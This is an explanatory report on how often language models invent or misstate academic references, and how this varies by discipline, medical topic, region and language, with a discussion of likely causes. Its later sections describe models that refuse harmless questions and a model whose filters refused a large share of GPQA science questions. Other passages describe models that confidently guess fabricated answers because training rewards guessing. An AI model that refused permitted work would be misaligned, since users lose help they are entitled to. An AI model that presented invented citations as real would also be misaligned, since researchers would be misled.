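These requests were easy in one respect, because the models could cite anything in the subfield. For data structures and algorithms, they cited the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* more often than any other real work. A researcher with a narrower question can't use such classics and may get more invented references. References to recent work are also riskier. Xu and colleagues rejected 27.6% of the references that models dated to 2000 and 98.8% of those dated to 2025.

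### Differences within a medical specialty

The fabrication rate can vary as much between neighbouring topics as between disciplines. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one on digital treatments. They searched for all 176 references in several databases and looked through the relevant journal issues before classifying a reference as fabricated.

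| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Real and free of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 68 | 4 (6%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 10 (21%) |

GPT-4o invented almost five times as many references on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder as on depression, which is by far the most studied of the three. A psychiatrist who had learned to trust its references on depression could therefore be misled on the other two. The result comes from only six reviews, though, so one poor review can change a rate a lot. For binge eating disorder, 46% of references were invented in the review of digital treatments and 17% in the general review. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general review had the higher share, at 32% against 24%, so narrower topics aren't always riskier.

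Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested newer models in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries or strokes. In March 2026 they asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics, with search switched off. Two specialists, who didn't know which model had produced each reference, checked all 300. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The prompt asked for papers from 2020 or later, which probably raised all three rates.

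The rate of invented references ranged by topic from 7% for managing blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage to 50% for monitoring the brain with several instruments at once. The difficult topics differed between models. On dangerously high pressure in the skull, GPT-5.3 invented seven of its ten references and Grok-4 invented none. On the loss of blood supply that can follow a ruptured aneurysm, GPT-5.3 invented three and Grok-4 nine. Chance could explain some of these differences, since each model gave only ten references per topic, and Seifi and Seyfi call the topic results exploratory.

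A missing identifier was a useful warning sign, since the models gave none for 54% of the fabricated references, compared with 26% of the others. A working link did not prove that a reference was real, because three fabricated references had one. Similarly, Linardon and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the DOIs GPT-4o gave for fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles.

### Newer models, abstention and the wording of the request

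Models released in 2026 still often fabricate references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without search. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Some passages may have been impossible to complete correctly, because the original reference in 50 of them was itself a published fabrication.

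Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, inventing references in 10.2% of its responses, but it abstained in 52.1%. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. A model could have the same fabrication rate in every field but decline far more requests in some, so an audit needs to report abstentions for each field. The passages that Topaz and colleagues used span ten areas, from cardiology to public health, but they report results by model rather than by field.

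Many references to real papers were also wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each identified a real paper, with a working identifier, in about 77% of responses, so they would score about the same in an audit that checked only titles. But Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly for 78.7% of those papers, and Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7%. In the incorrect author lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were invented.

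The wording of the request can matter as much as the topic. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write 36 academic-style documents and found more invalid references when the citation instructions were stricter. With looser instructions, the systems more often made unsupported claims. This makes it risky to compare a rate for medicine from one study with a rate for engineering from another.

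### Does search close the gap?

All the rates above by discipline or medical topic are for models working from memory or for prompts that don't require search. Many researchers now use systems that search the web, which should make it easier to cite real papers. The evidence suggests that search helps, but that some fields are still worse served than others.

Enabling search does not always reduce fabrication. Xu and colleagues ran their requests with and without search, and the average fabrication rate was 52.7% without it and 54.8% with it. GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0% with search. The researchers used an intermediary service that may not offer the developers' full search tools, so this is weak evidence about the products most people use.

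Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and asked for full bibliographic records. The models could use their developers' own search tools. Because the papers were real, the test measured errors in the details rather than the invention of whole papers. The models got 86.8% of the details right in both materials science and quantum computing, 83.1% in AI and 77.7% in medicine. Only 1.8% of all the details were entirely invented, and missing details were far more common.

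How far medicine lags behind other fields depends on the system. Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same in medicine (88.8%) as in AI (88.2%), while GPT-5 scored 75.5% in medicine and almost 88% in materials science and quantum computing. Part of the difference may also come from the answer key. The program that collected the correct records succeeded for only 49% of the medical papers first sampled, compared with more than 95% in materials science and quantum computing, although a medical database supplied many of the missing records.

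The age and fame of a paper mattered more than its field. Accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for those from 2025 and 2026, a gap three times as large as the one between fields. Search did not make up for what the models had not memorized. Gemini 3 Flash came closest, with 83.4% on the recent papers, compared with 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The reliability of links is similarly uneven across many more fields. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems with web search gave as sources. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The average was 4.8% for models with ordinary search and 10.7% for the two deep-research agents, which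 search in many steps and write long reports, but the rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and only 3.5% for OpenAI's.

Rao and colleagues put questions from 32 fields to three models from 2025. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, with healthcare and medicine at 10.8%. These figures include links to real pages that have since disappeared, so they overstate how often models invent references, perhaps by more in fields whose websites change often. The share also varied by model. In healthcare, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

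Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a program that tests each link, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. Outside checks also improve bibliographic details. Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their records against ones fetched directly from databases, and the share of records with no errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

Models are poor at judging whether a reference is real from the reference alone. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them real, and the models judged only 38% correctly, even with search enabled. Agreement between models is more informative. In Naser's audit, 95.6% of the titles given by at least three models were real, compared with 16.5% of those given by only one. But keeping only the titles that several models give probably discards many real papers on obscure topics, where models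 have few references in common.

Search can also fail by missing papers, so a list of references can be entirely real and still be a poor guide to a specialised field. An audit of fabricated references won't detect these omissions. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) asked deep-research agents to find papers on how calcium binds to certain proteins. Even the best agent missed about half of the papers experts had chosen, and GPT-5.5 found 38.9%. The data the agents extracted from the literature were at most about 40% accurate.

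### Real references that don't support the claim

A reference can be real and correctly written even though the paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The fabrication rates above don't include this error. To measure it, someone must read the source and compare it with the claim, which takes far longer than searching for a title and often requires a specialist.

Rao and colleagues cite an evaluation by Du and colleagues (2025) of whether the pages cited by systems with search support their claims. The cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. Du and colleagues assumed that the pages could be opened, so these figures leave out dead links. Invented links made up 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's agent in the audit by Rao and colleagues, so on these figures its unsupported claims were more common than its invented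 links.

Checking whether a cited paper supports a claim is probably harder in some fields than in others, because software often can't read papers behind paywalls. Rao and colleagues describe a test by Li and colleagues (2026) in which programs detected wrong citations almost perfectly when the source was open, but with 66% to 80% accuracy when it was behind a paywall. Websites also blocked automated visits to 21–25% of the links in architecture, compared with 3–9% in law. According to Naser, structural engineering research appears mainly in subscription journals. The field had the most untraceable references in that audit, and it may also be one of the fields where software is least able to check the real ones.

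## Are models worse on the research of some regions?

Models probably give less reliable references for research about poorer countries. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the main study relied on identifiers that many real papers lack. The evidence on general knowledge is more mixed, and in tests from 2026 models' results for Africa ranged from the worst of any region to the best.

Three separate questions often get confused here:

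- Does the model know facts about a region, such as how many laws on artificial intelligence Kenya has passed?
- Does it know the regional literature, such as studies of how Kenyan farmers look for information?
- Does it perform as well in the region's languages as in English?

A model could know a lot about a region but little of the research published there. It might know Kenya's history from encyclopedias, for example, but very little of what Kenyan journals publish. How well models know a region's research matters most to researchers, but it is the question with the least evidence.

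### References by country

*Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (Kim, Kipchumba and Min, 2025) compared the references that models gave for ten countries. It tested DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. All four models are now old, and all but DeepSeek V3 were small for their time.

In each prompt, Kim and colleagues asked for 20 journal articles, with DOIs, about information behaviour in a named country. They chose this library science topic, which covers how people look for, use and share information, because researchers have studied it in all ten countries. The models returned 3,451 of the 4,000 references requested. Most of the shortfall came from Gemini, which returned about 11 references per request. A program then looked up each DOI at Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs, and counted it as invalid if Crossref had no adequate record.

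More than 80% of the DOIs were invalid for the poorest group of countries in the study (India, Kenya and Bangladesh), compared with about 48% for the United Kingdom and 50% for South Korea. Almost all of Gemini's DOIs for Bangladesh were invalid. The World Bank classes all three countries in the poorest group as lower-middle-income. The study included no low-income countries, such as Malawi, where the rate could be even higher.

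The gap between the richest and poorest groups depended on the wording of the request. It was about 30 percentage points for studies of how people seek information and 13 points for studies of what information they need. The gap was also smaller for recent papers. Among references dated to the 2020s, the rate was about 80% for the poorest group and 65–75% for the others, so the models were unreliable on recent work for every group.

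A user would have had little warning of the problem. Nearly all the references for India and Bangladesh had an author, title, year, journal and DOI, so they looked at least as complete as those for richer countries.

### How much of the gap comes from missing DOIs?

A model can give an invalid DOI for a real paper. Kim and colleagues checked only the DOIs, not the titles or authors, so their figures are not fabrication rates. The rates of invalid DOIs and invented papers can differ widely, as they did for GPT-3.5's references in the humanities.

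This matters for comparing countries because the prompts required a DOI for every article, and many journals in poorer countries don't register DOIs. A model that correctly named a Kenyan paper without a DOI would have had to either ignore that instruction or make up a DOI.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite two findings on its size. Gathama and colleagues found that 45% of the references in the first issue of the *Kenya Eye Health Journal* had no DOI. Chavarro and colleagues reported that 47% of the journals using Open Journal Systems, a publishing program, come from low-income countries. Many of them are missing from global indexes, partly because of barriers to registering DOIs.

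As a rough calculation, suppose models recall the literature on Kenya exactly as well as the literature on the United Kingdom, for which about 52% of the DOIs were valid. If 45% of the Kenyan papers have no DOI, the valid share falls to 0.52 × 0.55, or about 29%, and the invalid share rises from 48% to 71%. Missing DOIs would then create a gap of 23 points without any difference in recall. The invalid shares for India and Bangladesh were above 80%, at least 32 points higher than the United Kingdom's, so missing DOIs would leave at least 9 points unexplained.

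The true effect of missing DOIs is probably smaller than 23 points. The 45% figure comes from one issue of a medical journal and describes the works it cited, not Kenyan research as a whole. The prompts were also for research about a country, wherever it was published. International journals publish many studies about India and Bangladesh and register DOIs for them, so a model with good recall of this work could have filled much of its list with valid references. Missing DOIs are an especially poor explanation for Gemini's almost total failure on Bangladesh.

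The check has two other weaknesses. A DOI that works may belong to a different paper, so some of the references that passed were probably invented too. Crossref is only one of several agencies that register DOIs, so a genuine DOI from another agency could fail the check. China and South Korea have their own agencies, which may have inflated the rates for those two countries, but this is unlikely to explain the high rates for India, Kenya and Bangladesh.

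A better test would be to search for each title in several databases and have librarians in the country look for any titles that are missing. Kim and colleagues have released their full set of references, so others could do this without running the models again. For now, the study is good evidence that these models gave less usable references for the three poorest countries, but only weak evidence of how many more papers they invented.

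### Facts about different regions

Early tests found that models knew less about Africa. Kim and colleagues report that WorldBench, a 2024 test of 20 models on national statistics, found error rates 1.5 times as high for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. HiST-LLM, a history test from the same year, drew its questions from Seshat, a databank on past societies. Accuracy ranged from 33.6% to 46% across the models tested, and it was lowest for Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. The best of those models was GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

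Newer results are mixed. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asked 34 models 9,045 questions that each call for a list of facts, such as which American college teams went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. Each list's score combined the share of its items that were correct with the share of all correct items that it included. GPT-5.4 scored 36.5 out of 100 without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7 with it.

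The models did best on South America, North America and Europe, and worst on Africa and Asia. This held for large and small models from every developer tested. However, 78% of the questions concern North America, which leaves about 2,000 for all the other continents. The questions also come from Wikipedia tables on subjects such as sport, films and politics, so they test knowledge of general facts about a region rather than of its research.

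Quiz questions gave almost the opposite result. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open models on 8,640 multiple-choice questions from a French quiz site, and used another model to label the continent each question concerned. The models averaged about 58% on questions about Africa and 51% on questions about Europe. Even models from European developers did worst on questions about Europe.

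The choice of questions probably explains this result. Many of the questions about Africa concern Ancient Egypt or famous cities, which encyclopedias cover well, while those about Europe include French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. A French quiz writer naturally asks about more obscure things at home than abroad, so the result is poor evidence that models know Africa better.

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) used national statistics instead, which makes the questions more alike across countries. Hung asked four open models, including Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, for figures such as the number of AI publications or AI laws in a given country and year. An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the true value. Accuracy was 35.1% for Africa, 30.2% for the Americas, 28.1% for Asia, 24.4% for Europe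 and 23.5% for Oceania.

Hung doubts that the models really know more about Africa, and offers two other explanations. The first is that the 10% rule favours countries with few publications. In Hung's example, an answer of 40 publications is right if the true number is 44, but an answer of 12,000 is wrong if the true number is 15,000. The example is unconvincing because the second answer is also further off in percentage terms. A 10% margin is strict for small counts, since only an answer of five is right for a country that published five papers.

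A different reason small numbers may help is that many of them are zero. Most countries passed no AI law in a given year, and a model can guess this without knowing anything about the country. The four models were most accurate on questions about regulation, at 42.2%.

Hung's second explanation is that different statistics exist for different countries. Figures on the computing power and size of AI models are available for only about two dozen mostly rich countries, and the four models tested got 1.8% of these right, which lowers the average for rich countries. But the models still did better on Africa than on Europe after Hung adjusted for question theme, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Comparing countries on one statistic at a time, and leaving out the zeros, would be more informative.

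The models abstained on fewer than 0.1% of the questions, although 71.8% of their answers were wrong figures. Users would therefore have had almost no warning of errors, whichever region they asked about.

### Reading texts about different regions

A model may also interpret material from some regions less accurately, even when it has the text in front of it. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested models on 567 descriptions by anthropologists of rituals from 73 cultures. The models had to identify features of each ritual, such as dancing, fasting or its purpose, and Goodall and colleagues compared the answers with an expert's. Scores were low overall, and the best was 0.41 out of 1.

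Six of the seven models received the texts themselves. Four of these six did significantly worse on texts about North America than on texts about at least one other region, and three did worse on Oceania. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the two best models, did better on texts about Africa than on those about North America, Asia or Oceania.

The differences were small, at about 0.04 on the same scale, and only 47 of the texts were about North America. Many of those texts probably describe Indigenous peoples, and language models may be no more reliable on their rituals than on those of a people in West Africa. A continent is a broad category, so a model that does well on American sport or politics won't necessarily do well on other American subjects.

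The table compares the four tests from 2026.

| Test | Task | Strongest region | Weakest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | Recall lists of facts | The Americas and Europe | Africa and Asia |
| Mosolova and Seddah | Answer quiz questions | Africa | Europe |
| Hung | Recall national AI statistics | Africa | Oceania and Europe |
| Goodall and colleagues | Identify features of rituals in a text | No consistent leader | North America and Oceania |

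These tests show that a ranking of continents depends heavily on the questions, as rankings of disciplines do, but none of them measures whether a model knows the research from a region. The list questions are the best evidence of a gap in general knowledge, since test design could plausibly explain both results that favour Africa.

### Languages

Mosolova and Seddah also tested whether the language of a question matters. They asked the 30 models the same 3,300 quiz questions in six languages, so differences in subject matter can't explain the results. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch. Accuracy in French may have been high partly because the questions come from a French site.

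Training languages clearly affected scores. LLaMmlein 7B, trained only on German, scored 46% in German and 36% in Spanish. Minerva 7B, trained on Italian and English, scored 44% in Italian and 34% in German. Models trained on many languages had more even scores. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, scored 61% or 62% in each of the four languages other than English and French.

A model that answers a question correctly in English but not in Dutch has probably learned the fact but fails to use it in Dutch. Asking in English may therefore recover some of the missing answers. It won't help if the model learned the fact only in another language, which could be the case for research published in local journals.

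All six languages are European and have a lot of text online. The gap could be much larger in Bengali or Swahili, which these results don't cover. The results also come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may be more consistent.

### What standard tests leave out

A model can be weak on a region without losing many points on a general test, because the test may have few questions about that region. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's widely used test of factual recall, and found that 362 (8.4%) were about the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

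Even this small share overstates the coverage. Colombia accounts for 128 of the 362 questions, and 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced them to a single contributor. The other 234 questions, 5.4% of the test, cover dozens of countries with most of the world's population.

If a model got 50% of the other questions right but only 25% of these 234, its overall score would be 48.6%, which is 1.4 points lower than if it had no regional weakness. Even if a developer halved the model's error rate on the Global South, the change in the overall score would be hard to distinguish from noise.

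Almost all of the 15,401 web pages that support SimpleQA's answers are also in English. Zahra and colleagues classed only 1% of the pages as non-English Wikipedia, and nearly half of those were Spanish pages about Colombian municipalities. The test therefore covers facts about poorer countries that are recorded in English-language sources, which models are most likely to have learned. A gap measured on these questions would probably be smaller than the gap on facts that appear only in local sources.

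Zahra and colleagues also argue that the test favours written records over oral and community knowledge because it requires a single, indisputable answer. They scored each question for this kind of cultural narrowness, but their two raters agreed poorly on several parts of the scale, so the scores are weaker evidence than the counts of countries and sources.

MMLU, a popular set of exam-style questions, has a similar problem to SimpleQA. Singh and colleagues, cited by Zahra and colleagues, found that 84.9% of its geographic questions focused on North America or Europe. A Bengali translation would measure performance in Bengali, but most of the geographic questions would still be about the same places. Singh and colleagues also found that models ranked differently on questions that required cultural knowledge, so a university in Dhaka that chose the model with the highest overall score might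 not get the one that served it best.

### Does web search help?

Search can make up for missing knowledge if the right source is online and the system finds it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested the ideal case by giving nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, and scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6 to 84.7, and Gemma 4 31B went from 16.0 to 80.5. If an equally good page existed for every region, most of the regional gap on such questions would probably disappear.

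The web covers some regions better than others. Goodall and colleagues included one model that searched the web, Perplexity Sonar. They gave it each ritual's name and culture and the source's author, date and title, but not the description, so it had to find the rest. It did significantly better on European rituals than on those from Africa, Asia, Oceania or any part of the Americas. The models that read the descriptions showed no such general advantage for Europe.

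Goodall and colleagues suggest that richer online sources about European cultures explain the difference. This is plausible, but only 23 of the texts were European, and no one ran the same model without search. Search was a poor substitute for the original document, particularly outside Europe. Sonar's best score was 0.23, compared with 0.41 for the best model that had the text.

Search tools can also exclude regional research by design. Kim and colleagues cite Ramesh and colleagues' finding that WildfireGPT, a system for questions about wildfires, filters out references without DOIs. Kim and colleagues still recommend that tools check DOIs automatically to catch invented references. A tool that discarded every reference without a valid DOI would also discard real papers from journals that don't register them. For regional literatures, it would be safer to search for the title elsewhere when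 a DOI is missing, including in regional collections such as SciELO, which began in Brazil, and African Journals Online.

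## Why are some fields and regions served worse than others?

The best-supported explanation is that models recall facts more reliably when those facts appear often in their training text. Recency and deliberate safety restrictions also have clear effects. Paywalls, missing books and unequal training by reward probably contribute too, but the evidence for them is indirect. Further training on scientific papers, one possible remedy, has made several models worse at giving references.

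### How often a fact appears in the training text

*NanoKnow* showed the effect directly in small models whose training text researchers can search. Outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models, so Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often the paper appears in that text. A highly cited paper's title and author names appear in many reference lists, lecture notes and blog posts, so they are probably more common in the training text.

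Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose training data end in June 2024, for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, without search. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched nothing. For the real papers, a program compared the model's version of the reference with the true one and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning practically identical. The scores rose with the logarithm of the citation count, and the best-fitting line was:

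- Similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

This gives 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Citation counts accounted for 56% of the variation in the scores, which is a lot for a single measure. A reference can still score fairly high and contain serious errors. In one that scored 0.80, the co-authors, journal and page numbers were invented.

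Niimi also reports two thresholds. GPT-4.1 begins to shift from making up details to recalling them near 90 citations, and it reproduces references almost word for word above about 1,200. Both are approximate. The first is the midpoint of a gradual S-shaped curve, on which the rescaled similarity is 0.50 at 90 citations, 0.77 at 900 and 0.92 at 9,000. The second comes from the least-cited paper that the model reproduced almost perfectly, which had 1,248 citations. Some papers with far more citations scored lower, including one with 12,218 that scored 0.82.

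Fame can even cause errors when several famous papers are similar. One paper on generative adversarial networks, a method of producing realistic images, has 19,612 citations. GPT-4.1 named its lead author correctly but gave a title that seems to blend the paper with surveys of the same subject.

Language models need to see some parts of a reference more often than others to get them right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with a paper's citation count, but it mostly got co-authors and journals wrong until papers had about 1,000 citations. Its accuracy on the publication year showed no relationship with citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year when the topic was popular, but the cause may be the prompt, which was a request for recent papers and included 2023 as a sample year. GPT-4.1 answered 2023 in all four cases where Niimi prints the wrong reference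 beside the real one.

If the same curve held in other fields, it would explain much of the unevenness. In a small field where even the leading papers have 50 citations, a model would get most of the details wrong. This remains an inference, however. Niimi tested only computer science because citation habits differ between disciplines. Highly cited papers also tend to be older, and the study doesn't separate the effect of age from that of repetition.

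Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review research on why models learn rare facts badly. A few facts appear very often in web text, while most appear rarely, and these rare facts make up the "long tail". The review describes several ways in which a model can lose them:

- Each time a fact appears in training, the model's parameters shift slightly towards it. A fact that appears 1,000 times gets about 1,000 such shifts. A fact that appears once gets one, and later text on other subjects can undo it.
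- A common guess often improves predictions more cheaply than a rare fact does. For a person born in eighteenth-century France, for example, a model may learn to predict "peasant" rather than the person's real occupation.
- A model stores more facts than it has separate places for, so they overlap, and common facts interfere with rare ones.
- When a model writes, its software usually discards very unlikely words, and the correct but rare word may be among them.

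The first of these follows almost directly from how training works. How much each of the others contributes in current commercial models is less certain, because much of the evidence comes from theory or smaller models.

Rarity can also affect how well models reason. Badhe and colleagues describe a study called MIMIC-RD, in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant symptoms and signs. A search tool that only supplied more facts about the patient would not have solved this problem. Their review describes a similar pattern in law, where models do well on bar exams but invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures.

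### Paywalls, books and languages

A model can learn only from text that its developer has obtained. If a paper is behind a paywall, the training text may include its abstract and other papers' descriptions of it, but not its methods or tables. The model could then identify the paper and summarize its main finding, but not give a melting point listed in one of its tables. The same could happen with a book if the training text includes only reviews of it. If so, poor access would harm answers about details more than it would harm lists of references.

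Some fields have more open text than others. Niimi notes that the training text of Meta's early LLaMA model included papers from arXiv, a free repository used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. For *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection for open-access review papers with more than 100 citations. They found enough in engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and the social sciences, but not in the arts and humanities, where they used articles from an online encyclopedia of philosophy instead.

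It is harder to show that these differences make models less accurate. Structural engineering fits the explanation, since its research appears mainly in subscription journals and it had the most untraceable references in Naser's audit. But it may also have fewer papers and citations than biomedicine or AI, which could explain the result. The humanities fit less well, because models gave a higher share of valid references in the arts and humanities than in other fields when Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested them. That could be because encyclopedia topics have famous classics that a model can cite. But when the researchers checked a small sample by hand, all ten of the real but irrelevant references came from the arts and humanities.

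Researchers could run a cleaner test by pairing free and paywalled papers from the same journal and year with similar citation counts, then asking a model about details that appear only in the full text. If models did equally well on both, paywalls would be a poor explanation for the gaps between fields.

Languages other than English are disadvantaged by how models split text, as well as by having less of it. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens, which developers usually choose to suit their mostly English training text. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in Amharic may break into many fragments, which makes its meaning harder to learn. Badhe and colleagues report severe drops in performance for Amharic and for Sepedi, a South African language. They also report that models do worse on Indian languages written in Latin letters than in their native scripts,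 even when the models appear to understand what the user wants. Language can therefore reduce accuracy even when a model has the relevant knowledge, although the very large regional gap in valid DOIs appeared in requests written in English.

### Recency

A model without search lacks information published after its knowledge cutoff and has little about work published shortly before it, because few other texts in its training data mention that work. References provide strong evidence that models handle recent work poorly. Xu and colleagues rejected almost all the references that models dated to 2025, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that accuracy on recent papers stayed low even with search.

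Language models should be less reliable in fields that depend more on new research. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about older research and 20% of questions about research from the past year. If recent research accounts for 5% of the questions in one field and 30% in another, the model's overall accuracy will be 77% in the first field and 62% in the second, even though its accuracy on each type of question is the same in both fields.

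Other causes can outweigh this one. AI research changes very quickly, yet language processing and AI had the lowest rate of untraceable references of the four fields that Naser compared. People write a lot about AI research online, so its papers are probably mentioned often soon after publication, while a new paper in structural engineering may take years to get the same coverage.

According to Badhe and colleagues, models also do worse on historical facts that people rarely discuss today, especially for regions where archives put their records online late or unevenly. A historian of such a region might therefore get poor answers about both recent research and old events.

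### Training by reward

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which they have the model attempt a task many times, score each attempt and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known solution, or run code to see whether it works, so a model can practise on millions of problems without anyone marking them. An essay on the causes of a war has to be scored by a historian, or by another model that may score it wrongly.

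In some fields, even people disagree more about what counts as correct. Abu Ahmad and colleagues recruited two people with degrees in each of five areas to judge whether evidence supported claims written by models. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities. The low figure is partly due to how kappa is calculated, since the two humanities judges gave the same label to 73% of the claims. Still, a model would learn much less from a reward based on judgements this inconsistent than from a reliable reward.

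This mechanism fits the rapid progress in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Practice on questions with exact answers can also greatly improve small models, as Shi and colleagues found with data analysis. Neither result shows how much of the gap between mathematics and history comes from rewards, because the two fields differ in many other ways. Testing the same model in each field before and after reinforcement learning would give a better estimate.

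Training for reasoning may also weaken recall. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models by requesting references on 50 topics in computer science. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-14B got every detail right in 2.9% of them. A version trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, did so in 0.4%. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. Imitating another model's reasoning differs from reinforcement learning, so this is only weak evidence about how the leading models lose or keep facts.

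How abstentions are scored also matters. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that if "I don't know" earns nothing, a model learns to guess. Guessing turns existing differences in knowledge between fields into differences in the number of false answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions in one field and 40 of 100 in another, and one guess in ten is right. If it always guesses when it doesn't know, it gives 9 wrong answers in the first field and 54 in the second. If it abstains instead, it gives no wrong answers in either field.

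Training can also make a model abstain too often. Badhe and colleagues describe models that learn to hedge on obscure questions, or to refuse harmless ones, because training penalises wrong or unsafe answers more than unhelpful ones. Users in a field with little training data could therefore get either more false answers or more refusals, depending on how the developer set the rewards.

### Specialised training

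When a model is weak in a field, a natural response is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection of text. Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested this approach for science by comparing seven models fine-tuned on scientific text with the general models they came from. All were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, much weaker than today's best. The test, SciFactCheck, contains 2,500 concepts, 500 from each of five broad areas. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph about a concept without being given any sources, then listed references for it.

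On average, the scientific models did worse than the general ones. In the median paragraph, the score for claims supported by a published review was 0.632 for scientific models and 0.667 for general ones, and the scores based on web evidence were 0.600 and 0.647. The differences were small and varied between models. SciTulu, for instance, was about as accurate as its general counterpart when judged against the reviews, and OpenScholar did better than its counterpart when judged against the web.

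The result for references was more consistent. All seven scientific models scored lower than their general counterparts on a measure that combines the share of valid references with their number. S1-Base-32B, for example, scored 0.231, against 0.373 for Qwen3-32B. This is the most trustworthy part of the study, because the automatic check of references agreed with a person in 90% of cases, while the comparison with published reviews agreed with human judges barely more than chance.

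Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite facts a model already holds. Earlier research found that training on new facts at this late stage can increase false answers. They also suggest that a model may pick up the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. The scientific models did use more confident language, but only by 0.03 points on a six-point scale. Because the models differed in their training methods and data, the study can't show which explanation is right.

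The study also doesn't explain why one field is worse than another. The losses appeared in all five areas, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues decline to rank the areas on accuracy because the quality of the evidence differs so much between them. Their results are mainly evidence against the assumption that a developer can fix a model's weakness in a field by fine-tuning it on that field's papers. Adding the papers to the much larger pretraining data might work better.

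### Deliberate restrictions

A model's developer sometimes blocks it from answering questions it could answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with automated filters that screened requests about subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Outside developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had switched on this fallback.

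Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 on the GPQA Diamond science questions in two ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference is about 75 of the 198 questions, all of which Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filters must have blocked at least 38% of the test.

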